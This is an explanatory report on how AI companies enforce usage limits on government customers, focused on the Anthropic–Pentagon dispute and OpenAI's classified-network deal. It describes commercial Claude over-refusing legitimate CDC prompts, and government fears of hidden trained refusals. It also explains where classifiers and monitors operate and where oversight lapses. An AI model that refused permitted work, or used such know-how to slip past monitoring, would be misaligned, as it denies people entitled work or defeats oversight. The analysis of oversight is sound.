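# How AI companies enforce usage limits on government customers: cloud-only deployment, safety layers and company staff

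## Where a vendor can enforce a limit on a government customer

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sell them to governments. Each model comes with a usage policy, a list of uses that the customer agrees to avoid. A few of those uses are red lines, which the company says it will not allow on any terms. Two that keep coming up in sales to the military are mass surveillance of a country's own people and weapons that a model directs without human control. The best-documented disputes involve the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has used the name Department of War in official documents since September 2025.

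To enforce a limit on how a government uses its model, a vendor needs more than a written policy. It can rely on an enforceable contract, training that makes the model decline, or software and staff that watch for forbidden requests. The software and staff work only if the vendor has access to some point on the path between the user and the model. The more secret the work, the fewer of those points the vendor can reach. For example, a government may run the model on its own network, cut off from the internet and from the vendor.

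### The path of a request

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a US military command has several thousand intercepted messages and wants a list of the senders who mention a certain shipment. The analyst types the request into an application. For unclassified work, that might be GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own generative AI platform. On a classified network, it might be the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir built. The Pentagon runs commercial models in both places. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary by workspace.

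The application adds standing instructions to the messages and sends both to the platform of a prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract and buys in other firms' products. The platform calls a model running on a cloud provider's servers, and the answer comes back through the same layers. One company may fill several of these roles, or each layer may belong to a different firm. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets security rules for the Pentagon's cloud suppliers. Its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) gives the example of provider A's software running on provider B's infrastructure in provider C's data center, and holds the firm with the Pentagon contract responsible for security at every layer.

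A usage policy passes down a similar chain of agreements. The contract is the earliest place to set a limit, and vendors are free to set one there. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes the belief that they can't as a misunderstanding of procurement law. It explains that how far a vendor can restrict government use depends on how the government buys the product and what the two sides negotiate.

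Enforcing the restriction is harder because of the standard disputes clause in federal defense contracts, as Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. A contractor who thinks the government has broken the terms can file a claim, but meanwhile it must keep working and follow the decisions of the contracting officer, who works for the government. That officer's decision on a claim is final unless the contractor appeals in time. Trope's example is Project Maven, under which Google supplied image recognition for drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel the contract. In Trope's reading, Google probably had no right to cancel, and stopping work would also have hurt its record when bidding on future contracts, so it finished the job and declined the follow-on contracts. The clause does not apply to every deal. Agreements for prototypes can fall outside the standard procurement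 rules, and in those cases the parties also negotiate how to handle disputes.

A missing feature in the application can also limit use. One US official told Vincent that GenAI.mil gave users no way to connect their own software or build agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks by itself. This restricts use quite effectively, but the Pentagon controls the application and can add these features at any time.

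When the request reaches the model, safety training applies. This is the part of a model's training that makes it decline certain requests. Its effects are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it works without a connection to the vendor. Its weakness is that the model receives only text and has to guess the purpose behind it. The analyst's request reads the same whether the messages came from foreign smugglers or from Americans whose messages the government should not have collected. A model can also refuse too much. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then had to arrange access that suited the agency's work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a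 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

Vendors call the combination of safety training, classifiers, monitoring and account controls a safety stack. Classifiers are separate automated systems that a vendor can place around the model to read prompts or answers and score or block the ones that look forbidden. A classifier is a limit only if it can block something or if someone who can act on its scores sees them. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers, had a monitor that could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read its scores.

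Some misuse shows up only across many requests. A question about one person's movements could come from a missing-persons case, but ten thousand such questions in a week look like surveillance. Someone has to keep logs and read them to catch the pattern. Microsoft lets authorized employees examine flagged prompts and answers in its commercial cloud, on secured workstations and with a manager's approval for each access.

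If the reviewer finds a breach, the last step is to cut off the account, which only the company running the service can do directly. The law can take away the company's right to do this even when it is technically able to. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the dangerous fiction of all lawful use* quotes draft US rules for civilian purchasing that would require AI suppliers to grant the government an "irrevocable" license for "any lawful Government purpose".

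The last way to enforce a limit is through company staff. A forward-deployed engineer, a vendor employee who works alongside the customer and fits the product to its tasks, may learn things that no log contains, especially what the customer does with the answers. The vendor's technical layers cover an answer only until it reaches the customer. A classifier may still stop the list of senders on its way back to the analyst, but once the analyst has pasted it into a targeting system, nothing in the vendor's safety stack can detect what happens to it.

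### Four settings, four questions

Which of these limits a vendor can use depends on who runs the hardware, who sees the prompts, who can change or stop the model, and who decides that a breach has occurred. All four vary a good deal between the settings where governments use these models.

| Setting | Who runs the hardware | Who sees the prompts | Who can change or stop the model | Who decides that a breach has occurred |
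|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own commercial service | The vendor, sometimes on rented servers | The vendor, within its privacy terms | The vendor | The vendor |
| Authorized government cloud region | A cloud provider, with screened staff | The customer, and the provider to a limited degree | The provider | Mostly the customer, who has the duty to detect misuse |
| Classified network hosted by a third party | A cloud provider or contractor, on dedicated machines | The government, and the host if the contract allows it | The host and the government | In practice the government |
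| Edge deployment | The military unit | The military unit | The military unit | The government |

A vendor has the most control in its own commercial service. There Anthropic can train the model, run safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and hold users to a policy. Large customers can still negotiate less monitoring. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, where it says automated systems and staff analyze prompts and answers for signs of a violation. Customers who qualify can apply for modified monitoring without human review, though Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate.

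A model's maker can also lose sight of how the model is used by selling it through another company's cloud, even when no government is involved. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many companies through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, it copies each model into accounts run by its own team, and the model's maker has no access to those accounts, the logs, or customers' prompts and answers. For some models, Amazon monitors use itself. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, runs automated checks on it, and may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. Some customers can get an exemption from the storage. Amazon shares none of this data with the makers, and it may suspend a customer who breaks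 the terms or does not answer its questions. Anthropic therefore writes the rule but relies on Amazon to detect violations and enforce it.

An authorized government cloud region is a separate set of data centers that a provider reserves for public-sector work. Two systems of approval govern it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is the US government's common procedure for checking the security of cloud services: accredited outside assessors test a service against a list of controls, and FedRAMP High is the most demanding list. The Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels, which DISA defines by how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss would do:

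- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy requires agencies to protect.
- Level 5 covers information of that kind that needs stronger protection, along with unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret, the middle of the three main US classification levels.

Level 2 is for public and other low-risk material. The Pentagon also refers to a Level 7, which DISA's January 2025 guide does not define. For anything above Secret, the guide refers readers to the intelligence agencies' own cloud services. For approval, DISA first gives a provisional authorization to a particular service rather than to the whole company. Then an official on the military customer's side accepts the remaining risk for the specific use. Claude received its authorization for FedRAMP High and Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

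Assessors for these approvals check whether somebody could steal, corrupt or knock out the government's data. They don't check what the government does with the model, including whether it follows the usage policy, and the vendor's employees are among the people whose access they want to restrict. Microsoft, for example, promises customers of its government region that only screened US persons could have access to the systems that process their data. That is a sensible security measure, but it doesn't help anyone spot misuse.

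As Microsoft described its government region in 2025, the customer was responsible for detecting and mitigating use that violated Microsoft's terms. Some of the abuse monitoring was switched off and no feature stored customer data at rest, so a reviewer would have had little to read. Filters on prompts and answers stayed on by default, but a customer could apply to modify those too. A government agency that respected the policy would have had adequate tools to police itself, but nobody outside the agency would have been in a position to notice a violation.

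Classified networks require more separation. DISA requires all Level 6 infrastructure to be dedicated and separate from the provider's other machines, and users reach it through private connections to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information. The technology inside is supposed to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product. OpenAI's models reached these networks through Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) announced that DISA had authorized them in early 2025 for Level 6 on Azure's Secret cloud, and that they had also gained approval for its Top Secret cloud.

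The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in this setting ended when it handed over the model, either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. The company could not view prompts, and it could not access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. The court also found that Claude cannot be patched like ordinary software, so any change requires training a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test themselves before approving. These findings rest on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut, though it had earlier argued the opposite. They are consistent with what Amazon publishes about its commercial service, and with an answer that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Bloomberg News. Asked whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know, according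 to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

If the customer agreed, a host could run a vendor's classifiers alongside the model on a classified network and let cleared vendor staff read the results. OpenAI says it obtained such terms in February 2026.

In edge deployment, the model runs on the device that uses it, such as a drone or a vehicle, perhaps with no network connection. Safety training still works there, and so would a classifier small enough to fit on the device, but the owner can remove the classifier and, with enough skill, retrain the model. The vendor gets no logs unless the unit sends them. When a part of the Pentagon owns the infrastructure, its own official also grants the security authorization. Some vendors therefore insist on cloud-only deployment, in which the model stays in data centers and users reach it over a network. This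 keeps the model off the weapon, though a weapon with a working data link could still query it. Makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have much the same problem wherever the models run. Amazon's storage rules for OpenAI's models exempt the open-weight ones. DW notes that Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models, is now among the Pentagon's suppliers for classified networks.

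### Why the question became urgent

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop agentic workflows, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, for national security missions. The Pentagon did not specify which missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025).

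More detail came out a year later, when The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. The agreements were for prototypes, for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and they involved far more contact than a software license would. The companies could receive briefings on military operations and threats. In return, they would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own products and join simulated exercises. A vendor in that position knows a fair amount about what its customer plans to do, but enforcing a usage policy requires seeing what the customer does on a given day. The prototypes became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, where vendors see the least of what the customer does.

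In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the vendor's policy prohibits it.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then made this a general rule. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy, he wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wanted three million military and civilian personnel to have leading models at all classification levels, with computing power "from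 datacenters to the edge", and he created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which a model does what people intend.

The clause leaves the government to decide whether a breach has occurred, even where the vendor can still see the prompts. In its analysis of the terms OpenAI later published, Lawfare observes that a limit defined by reference to legal authorities leaves the interpretation to the Pentagon, so enforcement depends on authorities the government controls. There is still a respectable argument for the clause. Elected governments make the law, and few people would want a software company to decide which lawful military operations may go ahead.

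One part of the memorandum gives vendors some leverage. Hegseth wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made that a main criterion for future purchases. A company that has no control over a model it has already delivered can still withhold the next one, and under that schedule the customer would soon notice the loss. The loss is smaller if the company has many rivals. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, and that it had already moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers, Vincent reports.

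On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several were included at least partly because they host other companies' models. A host that has agreed to lawful operational use has little reason to enforce a model developer's stricter policy.

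## Anthropic's Claude Gov: limits written in the contract

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, well before the agreements of July 2025. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, the versions that Anthropic builds for national security customers. Anthropic always barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means combat in which a model directs weapons without human control. The company had almost no way to find out whether the Pentagon was complying with either ban.

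### The deployment and its two bans

The Pentagon reached Claude through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, the contractor behind the Maven Smart System. Other defense contractors built Claude into their own products or used it to make them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the platform partners were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Under Secretary Emil Michael likewise wrote in a memorandum of March 2, 2026 about the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If a military unit had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have complained to a partner first, and the partner would then have had to side with either its supplier or a very large customer.

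Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than the commercial versions, which may refuse to work with it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes this difference. Refusing makes sense when a member of the public pastes in what looks like a secret cable, but it doesn't help an analyst whose job is to read such cables.

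Anthropic also loosened its usage policy for government customers through an addendum. As of January 2026, the terms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. When the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" in the fall of 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop its remaining restrictions except the two bans.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the limits in a long email exchange with Michael. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that a mistake could kill American service members or civilians. His argument on surveillance rested partly on Anthropic's view that the law did not anticipate what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans. He also warned that Claude might be "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". In January 2026 he wrote that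 the proposals came from knowing how "these particular models behave", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

These arguments have to be checked in different ways. The Pentagon could test whether Claude is reliable enough to direct a weapon, and the two sides could in principle review the results together. Testing the model would do much less to settle a dispute about surveillance, which depends on whose data an agency feeds in, how much of it, and what the agency does with the answers. Someone would have to find that out from the logs, which Anthropic did not have.

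The Pentagon used Claude Gov under both bans for more than a year. Anthropic says the Pentagon did not object to them when it began using the product. While the bans were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

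Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. He was in a poor position to know, but a frustrated customer would have had good reason to complain, and Anthropic says that outside the contract talks it heard only praise for Claude's performance. Perhaps nobody at the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes. Anthropic points out that the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, never said he intended to. The restrictions may also have caused no trouble because nobody checked whether the Pentagon followed them. We can't tell which explanation is right from the lack of reported problems alone.

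### What Anthropic could see and stop

The details of the deployment became public because of a lawsuit. After Anthropic refused to drop the bans, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. In his memorandum explaining the decision, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines.

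To rebut this, Anthropic had to show how little control it had. The District Court based its August 27, 2026 findings on declarations from Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy.

This evidence holds up fairly well, though it deserves some suspicion because a company accused of holding a secret switch has an obvious interest in looking powerless. The Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and had a strong motive to find a back door. The Pentagon had begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for software intrusions, and it did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. The government's lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing process in their own argument. By the time the court ruled, they had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model.

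Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, real-time safeguards, and the usage policy. Not all of them carried over to Claude Gov.

Of the three layers, only training could still affect an answer. It carried over to Claude Gov, with the changes for classified work. Nothing in the court's findings suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse the two forbidden uses in particular.

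Instead of the real-time safeguards, Claude Gov had the monitor, which recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything. Anthropic could not read the scores. A run of high scores might have pointed to surveillance, but only someone working for the government or the company hosting the model could have seen it. According to Anthropic's brief, once a partner platform had put Claude into military service, Anthropic could not operate or read any tool that monitored the model during use. This included classifiers, as well as probes, which are small detectors that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity.

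The only remaining limit was Anthropic's usage policy. The court called it "a purely contractual limit" on the Pentagon's work and said Anthropic was "incapable of enforcing" it by technical means.

The company also could not do anything to a model it had already delivered. A deployed model is static, meaning its weights do not change after delivery. Michael had worried about "drift", the possibility that Claude would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. He may have been thinking of ordinary software, which its maker updates, often without the user noticing.

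Any change required a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before use. Evaluators gave it prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared its behavior with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic answered questions and responded to feedback but did not carry out or supervise the tests. It had no comparable way to examine how the Pentagon used the model.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain the imbalance. Anthropic held Top Secret clearances for its facility and some of its staff, and the monitor was already producing scores. Cleared employees could presumably have read the scores if the customer had consented. Anthropic says that only the Pentagon could have given cleared Anthropic engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would have worked under the Pentagon's direction and oversight.

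### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The version of Claude that refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 was the commercial one, with its full safeguards. The court did not say what the prompts were about. A reasonable guess is that they concerned dangerous pathogens, since the agency studies them and commercial models are cautious about them.

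It isn't clear from the court's account what fix Anthropic and its partners arranged. It could have been an exemption from some safeguards or a different version of the model. The fix also seems to have taken a while. In the emails between Amodei and Michael, which began in December 2025, Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved".

The government's lawyers later cited the episode as one reason the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic. This argument was weak because the CDC had been using a product designed for the general public, and the District Court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome or thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

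The incident shows that technical safeguards can bind a government customer. They stopped a public health agency from doing part of its job, which a contract clause alone would not have done. A national security customer would expect many more such refusals, because so much of its legitimate work resembles what commercial safeguards are meant to prevent. That is a good reason to train a separate model for it and to be careful about adding filters that block prompts.

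How Anthropic found out also matters. Officials have a reason to report the refusal of a legitimate prompt, but not a useful answer to a forbidden one. A vendor that depends on its customers for information will therefore learn about excessive refusals much more reliably than about misuse.

### The war with Iran

Claude was still running on the Pentagon's classified networks in the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran. On February 27, Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement. In September, Vincent reported that the switch would take until October.

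The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon referred the outlet to a post by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if its sensitive systems include them. Claude may well have been one of the tools, given where it was installed, but none of this shows that it was used in a particular operation.

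Amodei could not do so either. He told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the airstrike that killed the schoolchildren. Taken alone, this is thin evidence about what Anthropic could see, because the head of a company with security clearances has other reasons to say little about a military operation. But his answer is what one would expect from the arrangement the court described. Anthropic received no prompts or scores and had no log to consult afterward. Information could still reach it through people, as apparently happened when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an earlier operation.

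Even if Claude did contribute to that strike, its use may not have broken the usage policy, which allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and banned autonomous warfare. Claude would probably have been within the rules if it sorted through reports and suggested a target, which an officer then reviewed and approved. If officers approved a suggestion every few seconds without reading it, the use would be much closer to the forbidden case. The prompts might be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to know how long officers looked at each suggestion and how often they rejected one. That information is part of the military's targeting process, so even full access to Claude's prompts would not have settled whether the policy was broken.

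The strike is therefore a hard test for a usage policy, because the public would especially want to know whether the vendor's limits held. Anthropic could repeat what its contract prohibited, but beyond that it had to rely on the Pentagon's word that humans had made the decisions.

### Training and the next version

Anthropic's lawyers wrote that, in practice, the company can influence how its models work for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". Before that point, it can decide how to train a model and whether to hand it over.

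The government came to see the training itself as the threat. At a D.C. Circuit hearing in May 2026, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, raised the possibility of red lines inside the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set aside the question of a kill switch, but said of the government, "They still have this concern, right? The model is unpredictable," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

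Anthropic could have tried to enforce its ban on autonomous warfare by training the next Claude Gov to decline any request to fire a weapon without a human decision. If the Pentagon planned to use Claude for that, its evaluators would have tried similar prompts, seen the refusals and either rejected the model or asked for a different one. An openly trained refusal is more reliable than a contract clause because it works even when nobody is monitoring how the model is used, but a company can't impose it on an unwilling customer that tests for it.

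Swingle feared a different kind of refusal, one that would appear only in situations nobody had tested. No test covers everything, so the worry is not absurd, but it applies to any company's model, as the government conceded in the California case. The District Court found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning such a refusal. The company's lawyers added that a saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms without objecting.

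The D.C. Circuit treated Claude's training as a form of control when it ruled against Anthropic, 2 to 1, in September 2026. Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

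The two courts reached opposite results on the designations, which were made under different statutes, but their descriptions of the technology were consistent. Anthropic had no control over the version of Claude the Pentagon was already running, but it had a good deal of influence over later versions the Pentagon would want.

That influence is a blunt way to enforce a usage policy. It doesn't help Anthropic find a breach. If the company learned of one and withheld its next model, the old one would keep working as before, and any unit misusing it could continue. The whole Pentagon would also go without the new model, including the many offices that had done nothing wrong. And the customer can turn to a rival, as Hegseth reminded Amodei in February when he said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

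Declining the next contract has similar limits. By refusing the new terms, Anthropic avoided consenting to uses it objected to, but it could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### OpenAI's charge against other laboratories

When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, it said that other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies to protect their national security deployments. For Claude Gov, the court record largely supports this. Anthropic had written the two bans only in the usage policy, and it could not check whether the Pentagon respected them. The monitor was almost useless for enforcing these bans because it blocked nothing and Anthropic could not read its scores.

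OpenAI's description leaves out the training, which probably prevented some harmful answers even if it did not target the two bans. It also understates what a contract can do. Much of the Pentagon's work with Claude passed through contractors, which employ lawyers who read the terms. If a program manager proposed building a surveillance tool on Claude, one of those lawyers could have said that the license did not allow it, and the project might have ended without any software blocking it. Outsiders would not know how often this happened, if it ever did.

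The Pentagon's behavior suggests that the clauses had some force. Its officials spent months trying to remove the two bans, though they could have left them in the contract and ignored them if they thought them meaningless. Some of this was surely about principle, since Hegseth and Michael objected to any company having a say over military operations. Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call it for permission when it needed an exception. But the Pentagon would also have had a practical reason to object to the bans if it expected to follow the contract.

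Contractual limits depend on the customer's good faith. They can deter a cautious official or a contractor with a legal department, but they do much less against a unit that has decided to go ahead anyway or sincerely believes its project does not count as mass surveillance. In an internal memo leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's alternative, the "safety layer" in its agreement, as "safety theater". Even if he was right, Anthropic had no better technical safeguard in place at the Pentagon.

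## OpenAI's agreement of February 2026: cloud-only deployment

OpenAI signed its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Zvi's blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026) dates the start of the talks to February 25. OpenAI agreed to permit all lawful uses, which Anthropic had refused to do, but said it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third. It argued that it could do both because it would control where the model ran and what software surrounded it.

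### The agreement as published

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, posted on February 28, 2026, lists three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or automate high-stakes decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

OpenAI said that its models run only in the cloud, that it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, and that it does not supply models without safety training. It expects to "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. It also said that cleared OpenAI engineers work with the Pentagon, that cleared safety researchers follow the deployment, and that it can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

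Zvi points out that Claude Gov already had much of this, including forward-deployed engineers and a safety stack with trained refusals and classifiers. The main difference OpenAI claimed was that it would run and update its classifiers itself after delivery, whereas Anthropic could not even read its monitor's scores. The public cannot check much of that claim, because the two paragraphs of the contract that OpenAI published do not mention the cloud, the safety stack or the engineers. The Intercept later obtained a version dated February 27 that does provide for the engineers, but the government had blacked out its entire section on "System Oversight".

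### The weapons clause

The published text begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", then adds "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". It doesn't settle whether OpenAI's safety stack is one of those protocols. OpenAI could argue that it is, and the Pentagon could reply that the words refer to its own procedures. The Pentagon would surely also expect to define its own operational requirements.

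The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the clause that implements it is narrower. The clause bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

Existing rules put few limits on autonomous weapons. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter asking Pete Hegseth what the new AI contracts allow (Warren 2026). The main rule is the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, objects that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. The US government has called the word a flexible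 term whose meaning can vary by weapon or situation.

The contract's wording also differs slightly from the directive's, because it refers to human control rather than human judgment. An aggressive Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive never requires human control as such, in which case the clause would apply to almost nothing. Most officials would probably read the clause more generously, but if they didn't, its wording would give OpenAI a weak argument.

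The contract narrows the red line on automated decisions in the same way. It bars the system only from making decisions that existing rules already require a human to approve. A program that scored citizens would violate the clause only if an existing rule required a person to approve the scores.

The last sentence on weapons requires rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. This condition is sensible, but it would be unnecessary if the contract ruled out such systems altogether.

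### Surveillance and bought data

On surveillance, the February text required the Pentagon to follow a list of existing legal authorities when it handled private information. The list included the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work. The text also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with those authorities.

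Critics immediately asked about data that the government buys. Data brokers sell records of where people go, what they read online and how they spend money. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, explained that US agencies may lawfully buy such records, and that letting AI analyze them in bulk could amount to mass surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). The main obstacle used to be the labor required. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of searching a month of text messages for mentions of a dissident. No agency could employ enough people to read them all, and a keyword search misses anyone who avoids the name. A language model could read every message and even give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

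Anthropic's talks had collapsed over this same kind of data. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reports that on the last day of talks, the Pentagon offered to remove loopholes such as "as appropriate" from its pledges but still wanted to analyze bulk data about Americans. Anthropic refused to allow this analysis, which could include search histories, movements and credit-card transactions.

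After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Under Secretary Emil Michael, and OpenAI announced an amendment on March 2. Under the amendment, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The amendment also states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal information it has bought. The February text had mentioned only private information. According to Axios' *Scoop*, that would have let the Pentagon analyze purchased location, browsing and financial data.

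The change was an improvement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought that a ban on using commercial datasets in this way would go beyond current law. In comments that Zvi collected, he then imagined how an "evil" Pentagon general counsel might get around it. In FISA, surveillance is a technical term for intercepting communications, so this lawyer would claim that running purchased location data through a model is only data analysis. He would also argue that tracking and monitoring suggest something that continues over time, so a single question about who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York is neither. Carson answered "Maybe" when he asked himself whether anyone would really read the contract this way.

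The word "intentionally" creates a different problem, because agencies often describe the information they hold on Americans as incidental, meaning that they gathered it while looking for something else. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them. Laperruque adds that the government has long treated searches of data it already holds as distinct from surveillance.

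The procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warns that the qualifier could negate the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or sets rules for incidental results. Without either, compliance would depend on how an official described a project, regardless of how the project affected the people in the data.

OpenAI read its contract more strictly. A spokesperson said that the Pentagon had not asked for this kind of analysis and that the agreement did not permit it. The spokesperson said that, in practice, the system could not analyze Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way", according to TechYes. The published clauses don't contain a promise that clear. The statement could still help OpenAI in a dispute over what the parties meant, if the Pentagon had understood the agreement the same way.

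The Pentagon accepted the amendment days after it had punished Anthropic for wanting something similar, which is hard to explain. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or disliked Anthropic's leaders. The qualifiers in the amendment may also have made it easier to accept.

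### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed in March that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. This may be the easiest surveillance limit to enforce, because OpenAI would mainly need to know which organization an account belongs to. That is far easier than judging whether an analyst meant to monitor Americans.

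However, the sentences that OpenAI quoted from the amendment do not contain the exclusion, and the company's accounts of it differ slightly. OpenAI wrote in its post that serving those agencies would require a new agreement, while Altman wrote that it would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, which sounds like a smaller step.

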